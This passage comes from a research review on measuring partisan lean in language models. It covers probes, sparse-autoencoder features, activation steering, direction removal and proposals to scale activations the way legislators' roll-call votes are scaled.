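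The model's text does not match this. According to Tam, the instruct model responded to all 84 prompts with neutral text that covered several perspectives. On Donald Trump's first presidency, for example, it gave the dates and began a list of key aspects. Tam reports no formal rating of the text, so a mild lean in emphasis or wording could have gone unnoticed, but text more partisan than a typical Republican tweet would be hard to miss.

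### What the 0.169 consists of

To find out where the number comes from, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation as the sum of a few features, some of which people can interpret. Tam trained it on the activations that the congressional tweets produced. It has 32,768 features to choose from and uses at most 64 for any one activation:

activation = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + error

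Here b is a constant that is the same for every text, each d is the direction of one feature, and each z is how strongly that feature is active. Because a reading is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, it splits into the same parts. For the instruct model's average reading, the parts are:

- constant: 0.114
- features: 0.041
- error: 0.013

They add up to 0.169, allowing for rounding. Tam thinks the constant is the point where congressional tweets fall on the partisan direction, and that it carries over into the model's readings because the autoencoder was trained on tweets. If so, about two thirds of the apparent Republican lean comes from the tweets rather than the model.

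The constant is better understood as the autoencoder's starting point, to which it adds features, than as the average of the data. The average of all the tweets must lie between the Democratic average of −0.086 and the Republican average of 0.080, and 0.114 is outside that range.

The constant also cannot explain why the model reads further right than Republican tweets, because the tweets have the same constant. Subtracting it from each average shows what is left to explain:

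| Text | Constant | Features and error | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Democratic tweet | 0.114 | −0.200 | −0.086 |
| Average Republican tweet | 0.114 | −0.034 | 0.080 |
| Instruct model, average of 84 prompts | 0.114 | 0.055 | 0.169 |

The whole gap of 0.089 between the model and the average Republican tweet is in the features and the error.

About 34 features pushed a typical prompt's reading to the right, by 0.232 in total, and about 30 pushed it to the left, by 0.191, which leaves the net 0.041 to the right. Tam traces 79.4% of this difference to a single feature, number 32143, which contributed about 0.03 per prompt. The percentage is high mainly because the difference is small. The same contribution is only about 14% of the total push to the right, so this feature is not the main source of that push.

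### Formal style as a confound

The tweets that activate feature 32143 most strongly share a format of numbered items, lettered sub-points, citations and the language of official investigations, though their subjects include civil rights, Chinese military spending and the January 6 attack on the Capitol. Republicans wrote 18 of the 20 that Tam counted. Tam concludes that the feature responds to a text's style rather than its political position. The instruct model tends to answer in formal, structured prose, and Republicans used that style more often in this collection, so the style alone moves the model's measured position to the right.

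Any probe fitted to partisan text can have this problem, because the regression uses whatever distinguishes the two groups. Suppose a probe had learned the rule:

reading = 0.1 × position + 0.1 × formality

with position running from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) and formality from 0 to 2. A casual conservative tweet would read 0.1. So would a very formal liberal answer, and a very formal balanced answer would read 0.2. The probe could separate tweets by party quite well and still rank these three texts in an order that has little to do with their politics.

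Register plausibly explains part of the 0.089 gap for the instruct model. But feature 32143 contributes only 0.03, so it could account for about a third of the gap at most, and less if the average Republican tweet also activates it. Other differences between tweets and prompts may account for the rest. For example, a tweet is a finished message with an author, while "Medicare for All would" is the start of a sentence.

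The distinction between style and policy is also less clear than the labels suggest. Tam assigned the labels after looking at the tweets that activate each feature most. By that method, the supposed style feature is 90% Republican, and one of Tam's policy features is 93% Democratic. The formal tweets also included border security, fentanyl and the withdrawal from Afghanistan, common themes in Republican criticism of the Biden administration, so the style feature may respond partly to content. A direct test would be to rewrite the same argument in several styles, write opposing arguments in one style, and compare how far the reading moves in each case.

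### Did training disconnect partisanship from the output?

Comparing the two versions leads Tam to the broader conclusion that training leaves the partisan structure inside the model but disconnects it from what the model writes. On this view, only the output is neutral, which is why Tam calls the neutrality a mask.

Part of the evidence comes from five features that Tam labelled as policy, including ones for attacks on Biden, Republican messages about crime and inflation, and progressive advocacy. They were active on a few prompts in the base model, but all five were at zero on all 84 prompts in the instruct model. The instruct model also used fewer features, 244 across all the prompts compared with 706 for the base model.

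A value of exactly zero does not prove that a feature was absent, because this type of autoencoder keeps the 64 strongest features and sets every other one to zero. Even a feature that ranked 65th would show as zero. The labels are uncertain too. In the base model, the feature for social justice advocacy was active on prompts about abortion and Planned Parenthood, but also on prompts about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam associates the feature for progressive advocacy, number 19268, with voting rights and democracy instead. Both descriptions may suit the tweets, but a conclusion about "policy features" depends on such judgements about what each feature represents.

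The steering test is better evidence because it changes the activations and examines the resulting text. Tam added multiples of a direction at layer 18 while each version wrote its continuation. The test covered two policy features, three style features and the full partisan direction, at five strengths and on 12 prompts, giving 360 texts per version. The base model called the federal government's diversity, equity and inclusion programmes "a good idea" without steering and "a joke" with the anti-Biden feature at the highest strength. With the same steering, the instruct model described the programmes' aims in neutral terms. Instructions for cooking a steak changed little in both versions.

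So at least one direction learned from the instruct model's activations has a political effect on the base model's text but no comparable effect on the instruct model's, which supports the idea of a disconnection. Tam's other political examples are weaker evidence because the base model already leaned the way the researcher steered it. For example, it wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" both with and without the progressive feature.

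Tam also reports that steering shifted the readings equally in both versions, and takes this as a sign that the internal representation still responds. But the equal shift follows from arithmetic, and would occur even in a model with no political knowledge. Adding six times a feature's direction always raises the reading by six times the overlap between that direction and the partisan one.

Tam's claim that training "severs" the path from representation to text goes too far. When Tam pushed the same instruct model along the full partisan direction in *The Amplifying Mirror*, it wrote that Medicare for All would be "a nightmare for taxpayers". *The Neutral Mask* cites this result as proof that the neutrality is fragile. Both studies are consistent with the more cautious conclusion that the instruct model's text resisted pushes along the single features Tam tested but changed under a push along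 the whole direction. The strengths of the pushes are hard to compare because the earlier study scaled them to the size of the activation and the later one used fixed amounts.

It is also uncertain whether training left the structure intact, because the probe and the autoencoder both come from the instruct model. Tam acknowledges that the base model needs a separate probe. With one, a researcher could check whether the two probes separate the parties equally well and whether their directions agree.

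Even if the disconnection is real, the comparison doesn't show which part of training caused it. Tam attributes it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but Meta didn't use that method to train Llama 3.1. Training the model to imitate balanced example answers might have been enough to cause it. The result also comes from only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and Tam expects that a model such as Grok, whose developer wanted a distinctive voice, would differ internally.

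### Anchoring the scale on comparable text

A raw reading acquires a political meaning when the researcher knows how similar texts with known positions read. Let L be the average reading of some liberal reference texts and R the average reading of some conservative ones. Then:

anchored reading = (reading − (L + R)/2) / ((R − L)/2)

On this scale, the liberal texts average −1, the conservative texts average 1, and their midpoint is 0. With the congressional tweets as references, the instruct model's score of 0.169 becomes 2.1, about twice as far to the right as the average Republican tweet. That is not believable for a model that lists arguments on both sides, so tweets are the wrong references.

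Better references would be liberal and conservative answers by the same model to the same prompts, in the same formal style, with the activations recorded at the same point. If the liberal answers scored 0.12 and the conservative ones 0.24, the midpoint would be 0.18 and the model's raw score of 0.169 would become −0.2, a slight liberal lean. If they scored 0.05 and 0.17, the same raw score would become 1.0, as conservative as the conservative references.

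In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) used this kind of anchoring on finished text. They had 11 models write passages supporting a proposal, opposing it and discussing it neutrally, on 14 topics and in 16 languages. Separate embedding models turned each passage into a list of numbers. For every combination of model, language and topic, the researchers fitted a probe to ten passages from each side and used it to place ten neutral passages between them. The neutral and partisan passages therefore had the same author, language and topic, and their prompts drew on the same set of genres, so none of these factors could produce an offset like the one between Tam's prompts and the tweets.

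The neutral passages varied in position. Of the variation that Amayuelas and colleagues could attribute to the model, the language or the topic, 62% involved the language of the prompt and only 12% the choice of model. Most of the language effect differed from topic to topic, so a fixed correction for each language would not remove it. But 88% of the total variation was among passages from the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, mostly because their prompts were worded differently. If activations vary as much, the average of Tam's 84 readings could depend heavily on the wording of the prompts.

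A measurement can be inaccurate even with good anchors. On individual passages, the scores of Amayuelas and colleagues correlated with human ratings at 0.31 to 0.37, while the human raters correlated with each other at 0.64. When scores were averaged over a whole topic, their correlation with human ratings was higher, at 0.51 to 0.77.

The references can also be lopsided. Suppose a model argues strongly for a proposal, so that an outside rater would put the text at 2, but argues against it only mildly, at −1. A balanced passage at 0 would then have an anchored position of (0 − 0.5)/1.5, or about −0.3, and would seem to oppose the proposal. In practice, an AI judge found that 14.5% of the paired passages were not equally helpful to the two sides. The imbalance was worst on gender, immigration and climate change, and it was in the same direction in all 11 models.

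Using the model's own centrist text as the zero point would not avoid the problem. If that text resembles the model's default answers, as in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, any lean in those answers becomes part of the zero point and goes unmeasured. Instead, human raters from both parties could check that the liberal and conservative references are equally committed before anyone uses them to interpret a reading.

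## Does the internal direction affect what the model says?

A probe can predict a lawmaker's voting score from information that doesn't affect what the model writes, as the letter-reversal task suggested. Researchers use steering to test whether the probe's direction affects the text. They change the model's activations along that direction as it writes and check whether the text becomes more liberal or more conservative.

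Steering models along political directions changes what they write, usually towards the intended side but sometimes towards the other. Steering is therefore a useful test of validity, because a direction unrelated to politics should not shift a text's politics. It does not settle whether the direction causes a model's lean when nobody is steering it.

### Steering with the lawmaker probes

Kim and colleagues steered three models with the weights of their lawmaker probes. In each selected attention head, they replaced the activation x with:

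x + ασθ

Here θ is the list of probe weights, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations, and α is the steering strength. A negative α should make the text more liberal and a positive α more conservative. For example, the activation (2, −1, 0.5) and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) give a reading of 1.6. With σ = 0.5 and α = 2, the activation becomes (2.6, −1, 1.3) and the reading rises to 2.6. The reading always rises when α is positive, so the experiment tests whether the later layers turn the changed activation into different text.

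The researchers made this change at every token, in the 16 to 96 heads that best predicted lawmakers' scores. They used seven strengths from −30 to 30, because beyond that range fewer than 40% of the texts were coherent. They combined these strengths with three models, nine issues and six numbers of heads to produce 1,134 texts, which GPT-4o rated.

When the researchers steered at least 64 heads, the correlation between α and conservative slant was 0.607 in Llama 2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. Squaring these figures suggests that steering strength accounts for about 37%, 16% and 15% of the variation in the ratings. Some of the rest probably comes from differences between issues, since a model can be more liberal on one issue than on another at every strength. The effect was positive on all nine issues and most reliable on immigration and abortion. The researchers suggest that these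 two issues attract a wider range of positions than free speech or trust in science.

Steering did not always replace the model's usual position. At α = 20, Llama 2 wrote that people should be able to marry whomever they choose, and then wrote that marriage should be between a man and a woman.

The direction also affected texts about events too recent for Llama 2 to have learned the parties' positions, so it does more than retrieve memorised party lines. Given a list of facts about a 2024 nuclear energy law, the model wrote in support of the law whichever way the researchers steered it, but for different reasons. It emphasised climate change and marginalised communities when steered left, and dependence on Russia and China when steered right. The correlation between steering strength and the essays' slant was 0.479 for this law and 0.470 for a 2023 car workers' strike, with 21 essays on each.

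The effect of steering depended heavily on which layers the researchers changed. Steering heads in the first 21 layers gave a correlation of 0.540, compared with −0.022 for later layers. Yet some late heads predict lawmakers' scores very well. One in layer 26 of Llama 2 had a rank correlation of 0.840, close to the best head's 0.854. A late change has fewer layers left in which to affect the text, but the result still shows that a head that predicts scores well may have little influence on what the model writes. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors by language models, notes that researchers have found the same gap between prediction and influence in several other domains.

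### Other political tasks

In a 2025 conference paper, Zhang used the same method on Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 to see whether the lawmaker direction affects tasks other than writing opinions. In one task, the models classified 240 statements as liberal, neutral or conservative. GPT-4o-mini had written the statements in the voices of 40 lawmakers, on topics such as abortion and military aid to Ukraine. Zhang then correlated the average label with α. A negative figure means that leftward steering produced more conservative labels and rightward steering more liberal ones:

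| Model | 8 heads steered | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

Llama 2 labeled most of the statements conservative when steered left, and most of the same statements liberal when steered right. Zhang concludes that the model classifies statements relative to its new position, much as a committed partisan might. If rightward steering had only made the word "conservative" more likely, the model would have used that label more often.

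The cruder effect might explain Llama 3.1, where four of the five correlations are positive. Zhang suggests instead that this model represents ideology and perceived bias as the same dimension. But the sign changes with the number of heads steered in both Llama 3.1 and Qwen, so it is hard to attribute a single pattern to either model. With only 32 heads steered, the correlation is negative in all three models.

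These correlations are not comparable with those of Kim and colleagues, though they look much stronger. Each of Zhang's figures comes from seven averages, so it measures how steadily the labels moved, not how far. If the average label fell by just 0.01 at every step, the correlation would still be a perfect −1.

Simulated votes were harder to steer. Zhang told the models to answer as a liberal or as a conservative and asked whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. When answering as liberals, all three models overwhelmingly chose Biden at every steering strength. When answering as a conservative, Llama 2 became more likely to choose Biden as Zhang steered it to the right. The paper reports that Llama 3.1 moved in the expected direction and that Qwen hardly moved. Zhang's 2026 thesis describes the results more cautiously, as a weak and inconsistent rightward shift in both Llama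 3.1 and Qwen.

The thesis offers two explanations for this resistance. Votes may depend on information that the direction does not capture, such as the model's associations with each candidate, or the assigned role may already have moved the activations so far that steering adds little. The second explanation fits the liberal role well, since the instruction almost determines the answer, but that explanation does not account for why rightward steering produced more votes for Biden. Zhang suspects post-training is the cause, but testing that would require comparing the results with those from base models.

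In the last task, Llama 2 had to rewrite the 240 statements in neutral language. Steering shifted the rewrites towards the chosen side, according to GPT-5's labels. Leftward steering produced fluent progressive prose. For example, it added "systemic oppression" to a statement on transgender rights. Rightward steering often made the text less coherent.

This asymmetry may arise because the model starts on the left, so that pushing it right takes it further from its usual activations. One side could also lose fluency for reasons unrelated to politics, because the probe's weights may reflect non-political differences between the lawmaker prompts, and reversing the sign of α reverses those too. The asymmetry was also different in the classification task, where leftward steering was less effective than rightward steering.

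### When steering reverses the expected side

*The Amplifying Mirror* tested a direction that came from text instead of lawmakers' names. Tam gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 150 prompts on contested issues and pushed its activations along the direction that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. Tam intervened at layer 18, where the direction is stable but many layers remain to act on the change. Each push was 15% to 30% of the size of the activation.

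| Prompt | Steered left | Steered right |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | give every American comprehensive insurance | be "a nightmare for taxpayers" |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | raise pay for about 41 million workers | cost the average family about $1,200 a year |
| Repealing Obamacare would | be "reckless" | raise costs for people with pre-existing conditions |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | a "grave threat" to democracy | "a power grab by Trump", though legal |

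The first two rows match what one would expect from the two parties. On Obamacare, however, the model opposed repeal even when Tam steered it towards the Republicans, who had campaigned for repeal for years. On adding justices to the Supreme Court, an idea associated with Democrats, the model reversed the parties' positions. It said Barack Obama opposed the idea when steered left and defended a larger court as constitutional when steered right.

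Tam interprets the Obamacare result as a change of style, with a politician's quotation on one side and medical associations on the other. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam acknowledges that, in general, amplification sometimes produced the side opposite to the one expected. The paper gives examples but no success rate, so it doesn't show how common these reversals are.

Part of the cause could be how the push is calculated. Tam describes it as proportional to the activation's existing reading. If that description is accurate, a prompt with a negative reading would move further left when Tam meant to push it right. But nearly all of this model's readings in the later study were positive, so this would explain few cases. The direction may also fit some topics badly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering works less well when individual pairs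 of training examples point in different directions. Tweets about health care and tweets about the courts could differ in this way.

Steering also changed which sources the model cited. The model invented quotations from real politicians, including a Republican congressman's estimate of the tax increase that Medicare for All would bring. It even gave different answers about where to move in the United States, suggesting Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered one way and cheaper cities such as Oklahoma City and Tulsa when steered the other. Advice about cars and home energy showed no clear partisan change. General damage to the model would have affected every subject, so this selectivity is some evidence that the direction carries political and cultural associations.

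### Why some models are easier to steer

In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Google's Gemma 2 9B. They computed steering directions from 874 political statements and tested them on 126 others. As they steered the models harder to the right, Gemma gave steadily more conservative answers and almost never refused. In Llama, refusals and other non-answers rose more than conservative answers did. These non-answers averaged between 6% and 11%, depending on the method and prompt.

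The researchers attribute the difference to Gemma having richer political features than Llama. Using sparse autoencoders, they found that an average test statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. When they switched off 71 features they had selected as political, Gemma refused more often on most topics. They conclude that Llama's refusals come from a lack of political knowledge rather than from safety training.

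The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The 7.3 figure counts every feature that a political statement activates, whether or not the feature concerns politics. The two autoencoders also differ, and Llama's came from the base model, though the researchers steered the instruct model. Switching off 71 active features might disrupt Gemma whatever they represent, so the experiment needs a comparison with 71 unrelated ones. Tam's results also make a simple lack of knowledge less likely, because the same version of Llama, when steered, produced conservative arguments against Medicare for All. Post-training that discourages the model from taking sides seems at least as likely an explanation.

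The results also depend on how the steering is done. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) tried many ways of steering a smaller Gemma model on political leaning. The best had a win ratio (the paper's measure of success) of 0.74, but the median was between 0.38 and 0.52, depending on the setting. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) finds that probes often pick up directions that predict a concept but have little effect on later layers. Restricting the probes to more influential directions substantially improved steering. A model may therefore use political information even when steering fails, because the researcher may have chosen a poor direction.

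Even a perfect measure of steerability would not measure lean. Gemma moves easily in both directions, which reveals little about where it starts.

### Moving the text and explaining the lean

The gap between these two things is easier to see in a simplified equation:

slant of the text = a × r + c

Here r is the reading along the direction, measured from a neutral zero; a is the effect of that reading on the text; and c is the contribution of everything else in the model. Negative slant is liberal. Steering changes r, so it can be used to estimate a. The default lean also depends on c and on the value of r without steering.

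Suppose a is 2, the ordinary reading is 0 and c is −0.5. The text leans left by 0.5, and none of that lean comes from the direction. Steering can still remove the lean without changing its cause, since raising r to 0.25 makes the slant 2 × 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.

The same problem affects the use of steering to correct bias. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, report that steering reduced social bias by about 50% on English prompts. Their bias score counts keywords:

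bias = (progressive words − conservative words) / (progressive words + conservative words)

The progressive list includes "equality" and "diversity", and the conservative list includes "traditional" and "heritage". A text with four progressive words and no conservative ones scores 1, but a vaguer text that takes the same side without any listed words scores 0. Some of the reduction could therefore come from a change in vocabulary. Even a real reduction in bias would only show that the researchers had found a way to offset it.

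Several different directions can also have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found, in two models and for five traits, that directions at right angles to one another could change behaviour equally well. Successful steering therefore cannot show which of them the model normally uses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls what steering finds a "control handle". It takes further evidence to show that the model uses the direction in its own computation.

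Steering strong enough to make the text nearly incoherent may move activations well outside their ordinary range, where the value of *a* may differ from its value in normal use.

### Removing the direction

If a direction produces the default lean, taking it out should remove the lean. For a direction θ of length 1, the calculation is:

x − (x·θ)θ

In the earlier example, this turns (2, −1, 0.5) into (1.04, −1, −0.78), whose reading is zero. The rest of the activation stays as it was.

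Tam tried this at layer 18. The model gave a plain biographical description when prompted about Bernie Sanders, and gave both benefits and costs when prompted about the minimum wage. But some partisan content remained, and it did not all favour the same side. The model called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care" and predicted a public health crisis if Congress repealed Obamacare.

Tam gives three possible reasons. The lean may be spread across the model's weights instead of lying along one direction, partisanship may occupy several directions, or later layers may restore what the intervention removed. The last possibility makes a failed removal hard to interpret, because a model could use a direction and still compensate when it is removed.

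The Medicare answer is also a problem because the same model described the policy neutrally without any intervention in *The Neutral Mask*. Removing the partisan direction therefore appears to have made the answer more partisan. The two studies may have presented the prompt differently, since some of the earlier outputs read like web articles with bylines. A fair test would compare answers to identical prompts with and without the direction, using raters who did not know which were which. It would also remove random directions to check that the effect is specific to this one.

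The researcher would also need to choose a replacement for the original reading. Zero is appropriate only if neutral text by the same model has a reading of zero. Otherwise, using the average reading for balanced answers is a better test. If this replacement eliminated the lean without otherwise changing the answers, that would be good evidence that the direction helps to produce the lean.

### Natural variation

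Readings also vary without intervention, which allows another test. If raising the reading by 0.1 makes an answer 0.2 points more conservative, ordinary answers whose readings differ by 0.1 should also differ by about 0.2 points. If they don't differ, the direction can change the text but does not explain why one ordinary answer is more conservative than another. In *The Neutral Mask*, the instruct model's answers stayed balanced while its readings varied, which is more consistent with the second possibility, though Tam reports no formal ratings of those answers.

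Kim and colleagues already have material for such a test. Raters could score the slant of the unsteered essays, ten from each model on each of nine topics, and compare the scores with the readings. They would have to compare essays only within the same topic, because essays on abortion may differ from essays on climate change in both slant and reading for unrelated reasons.

Readings from the middle of an essay may also reflect the text already written rather than cause it. Once a model has written a conservative sentence, that sentence becomes part of its input and can raise the reading. Taking the reading at the end of the prompt, before the answer begins, avoids this problem. A researcher could sample many answers to differently worded versions of one question and check whether these early readings predict the answers' slant. The researcher could then steer the model by amounts no larger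 than the natural differences between those readings to test whether the relationship is causal.

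## Can roll-call scaling be run on activations themselves?

Roll-call scaling can in principle be run on activations, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a full attempt. Political scientists use roll-call scaling to estimate legislators' positions from a table of their votes. Researchers who measure politics inside language models have mostly trained probes to reproduce positions that political scientists had already estimated. To scale activations the way political scientists scale votes, a researcher would need a table built from the model's internals, with substitutes for the legislators and the bills. There are several ways to build such a table, but each violates an assumption of roll-call scaling.

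### Borrowed scores

NOMINATE computes lawmakers' scores from their votes. Kim and colleagues needed existing DW-NOMINATE scores to fit their probes, because ridge regression requires a score for every lawmaker.

NOMINATE also estimates a cutpoint for each bill, the point on the scale where the bill divides the members, and the votes NOMINATE fails to predict show how well a single scale fits. A probe has no cutpoints, and its errors only measure disagreement with the NOMINATE scores it was trained on. If those scores place a member who casts protest votes, such as Ocasio-Cortez, too close to the centre, the probe learns to do the same.

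The borrowed scale seems to fit the activations reasonably well. Kim and colleagues also trained probes on the cube of each score, which keeps the lawmakers in order but squeezes the moderates together. The rank correlation stayed near 0.84, but the share of variation the probes explained fell from about 0.8 to 0.6. The activations therefore match the original spacing better than the distorted one, although much of that spacing is the gap between the parties.

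Researchers have already run real scaling on models' outputs. In the mock roll call described earlier, Aldahoul and colleagues scaled models together with members of Congress. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found the principal components of 184 Swiss parliamentarians' answers to 67 policy questions, then placed language models in the resulting space. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) used votes on motions in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain, and chose the weighted sums of votes that best matched experts' placements of the parties. The last two studies build their scales from human politicians' answers or votes, so an unusual language model cannot distort the scale.

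The table shows four ways to bring activations in.

| Design | Rows | Columns | Statistical model | Main assumption | Published attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Texts or prompts | Entries of an activation | Regression on known scores | The direction means the same in new kinds of text | Yes |
| Stance scaling | The default model and personas | Political statements | Factor or item-response model | Each cell measures agreement with a statement | Apparently none |
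| Persona map | The default model and lawmaker personas | Entries of an activation | Principal components or distances | Politics is the main difference between rows | With general roles, apparently not with lawmakers |
| Cross-model scale | Several models | Shared statements | Factor model or consensus map | A statement raises the same considerations in every model | For concepts, apparently not for lean |

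### Projection onto a learned direction

Both Tam and Kim et al. used projection. Tam's results suggest that readings can shift when new text differs in style or format from the text used to fit the probe.

Another problem, found in research on scaling political texts, is that predicted scores tend to shrink towards zero. In *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling*, Golub and Padó (2026) trained models on 1,005 election manifestos and predicted the left–right positions of 147 later ones. Their best method ranked the manifestos well, with a correlation of 0.88, but its scores were too close to zero even when they had the right sign. A rank correlation cannot detect this. The penalty in ridge regression has a similar effect, so a strongly liberal language model could look mildly liberal.

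A researcher can correct the probe's predictions by checking them against a second set of texts with known positions. If texts at −0.5 and 0.5 receive scores of −0.3 and 0.3, the researcher can multiply every score by 5/3. These texts must not have been used to train the probe, and they must resemble what the default model writes.

A projection also gives a number to text with no political content. O'Hagan and Schein (2023), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, ran into this problem when they asked GPT models to rate senators' tweets from left to right. The ratings matched the senators' overall positions much better when the model first classified each tweet as ideological or not, which excluded announcements such as "I'm running for reelection!" An auditor could filter text the same way before averaging the readings, but the result would depend on which subjects the filter classifies as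 political.

Researchers can also use projection without human scores. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-question personality test as each of 406 fictional characters, added up the answers, and looked for directions that matched the totals. In a political version, the model would vote on bills as different lawmakers, an item-response model would scale the votes, and a probe would learn to predict the resulting positions. The scale would come from the model's own behaviour, but the scaling would still use its outputs rather than its activations.

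### Scaling internal stances

The closest counterpart to a roll call would be a table with a reading from the model's activations in place of each vote. The rows would be the default model and a set of personas, and the columns would be statements such as "The government should ban assault rifles". Each cell would record how strongly the activations represent the statement as true or right while the model is in that role.

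In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) produced cells of this kind for a different purpose. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones and acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, using only uncontroversial examples. They then applied the probes to 360 contested claims and 300 contested actions in Llama 3.1 8B under three conditions: no role, a liberal Democrat role and a conservative Republican role. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, the median probability of truth from one probe was 86% with no role, 98% in the liberal role and well below 50% in the conservative role.

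The default model was therefore much closer to the liberal persona on these claims. Its written answers also tended to support liberal positions when it had no role. But the claims covered subjects such as climate change and election fraud, where one side's position is sometimes more accurate, so a truth probe can mix political agreement with factual knowledge. The probe for acceptable actions avoids some of this problem.

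A factor model could turn such a table into positions:

reading = a + bx + error

Here x is the position of the model or persona. Each statement has its own a, the reading expected at position 0, and its own b, called a loading, which measures how strongly the statement separates left from right. The item-response model starts with a similar straight line, then uses a curve to convert its value into the probability of a yea. The factor model doesn't need this conversion because it uses the reading itself as data.

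Suppose a researcher fixes a liberal persona at −1 and a conservative one at 1:

| Statement | Liberal persona | Conservative persona | Default model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban assault rifles | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Cut income tax | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

For the rifle ban, a is 0.6 and b is −0.3, so the default model's reading implies a position of (0.75 − 0.6)/−0.3 = −0.5. For the tax cut, a is 0.5 and b is 0.3, which gives −0.33. The two loadings are the same size, so the best estimate is the average, −0.42.

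Now suppose the default model's readings are 0.1 higher on every statement, perhaps because assistants tend to agree. The implied position is now −0.83 for the rifle ban and 0 for the tax cut, but the average is still −0.42. The shift cancels because agreeing with one statement is liberal and agreeing with the other is conservative. A projection onto one direction doesn't cancel the shift in this way, which is the best reason to try stance scaling.

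#### Continuous readings

Item-response models for roll calls are built for data in which every cell is a yea or a nay. *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025), for example, codes votes as 1 and 0. A researcher could count every activation reading above 0.5 as a yea, but this would treat 0.51 and 0.99 as the same vote. It would also discard an advantage of activations, because four continuous readings can show how far apart they are, while four legislators who vote without error reveal only their order.

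The factor model keeps that information but assumes a straight line, which cannot hold near 0 or 1 if the readings are probabilities. Using the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), removes the limits. On that scale, the move from 86% to 98% is a rise from 1.8 to 3.9, larger than the move from 50% to 86%. However, small errors near 0 or 1 also become large ones. Another option is to sort the readings into ordered categories and fit a graded response model, as *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) does with survey answers from 155 countries.

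Asking the model for a number is a poor substitute. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, found that models rating political texts from 1 to 9 used only a few of the numbers. Llama 3.3 70B gave most campaign advertisements a 1 or an 8. The measurements improved when the researchers averaged all the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, so that a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 6 gives 7.2.

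#### Statements instead of votes

A legislator chooses between a bill and the status quo, but a persona responding to a statement is given no alternative to compare it with. It might disagree with "Taxes on the rich should rise slightly" because it wants a large rise or because it wants none. A linear model would treat the two objections alike, just as NOMINATE treated the Squad's protest votes as conservative.

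One remedy is to write opposing statements in pairs and use the difference between their readings. The contested statements of Kozlowski and colleagues already come in pairs. Pairing doubles the number of readings, and someone has to make sure that the two statements in each pair are equally extreme and equally plausible.

Another remedy is to have the model choose between two statements. Wu and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to scale senators from paired choices. In that model, the chance that one item beats another depends on the difference between their positions. In tests by Licht and colleagues, paired comparisons measured better than direct ratings, but not better than the probability-weighted averages. The number of pairs grows quickly, with 100 statements making 4,950 pairs, so researchers usually compare a sample.

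#### A factor that is not political

A factor model finds whatever varies most, which may not be politics. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) analysed language models' answers to psychological questionnaires. The main component had an absolute correlation of 0.91 with a score for giving socially desirable answers. If each row of a political table were a different model, the main factor might similarly separate cautious models from blunt ones.

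The wording of the statements can also create factors. *semanticfa* (2026), a software package, analyses the similarity between questionnaire items without any respondents. It grew out of evidence that the wording sometimes produces the same factors as people's answers. A small study found this for one clinical scale, but for a common personality inventory the wording predicted almost nothing about the answers. A factor in activations could therefore reflect which statements discuss the same subject. The researcher should check that opposing statements on one subject load in opposite directions and that the factor separates personas of known liberals and conservatives.

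Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Tokens*, came close to this design with parties as the columns. They trained probes on parties' policy positions, found parts of the models' perceptrons that point in the same directions as the probes, and recorded how strongly descriptions of voters activated those parts. Across seven models and six national elections, the summed activations often matched surveys of voters better than the models' answer probabilities did. A scaling model could place the voters and parties on one scale, but Ball and colleagues used the activations to forecast party support.

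### Mapping lawmaker personas

A researcher could also skip the statements and compare whole activations. The model would answer the same set of questions many times, playing each of several hundred lawmakers in turn and answering once as itself. The researcher would average the activations for each role and look for the main differences between these averages.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of analysis on activations from three models playing 275 general roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. The main component separated fantastical characters from roles that resemble an AI assistant. The default model was 3% of the range away from the assistant end. On each of the next nine components, it was at least 27% of the range away from either end.

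A map of politicians would probably have the same problem, because the default model differs from every politician in being an assistant. Suppose it is 0.4 from a liberal persona and 0.8 from a conservative one in politics, but 3 from both in style. The total distances are:

√(3² + 0.4²) = 3.03 and √(3² + 0.8²) = 3.10

The default model is twice as close to the liberal in politics, but the total distances are almost equal.

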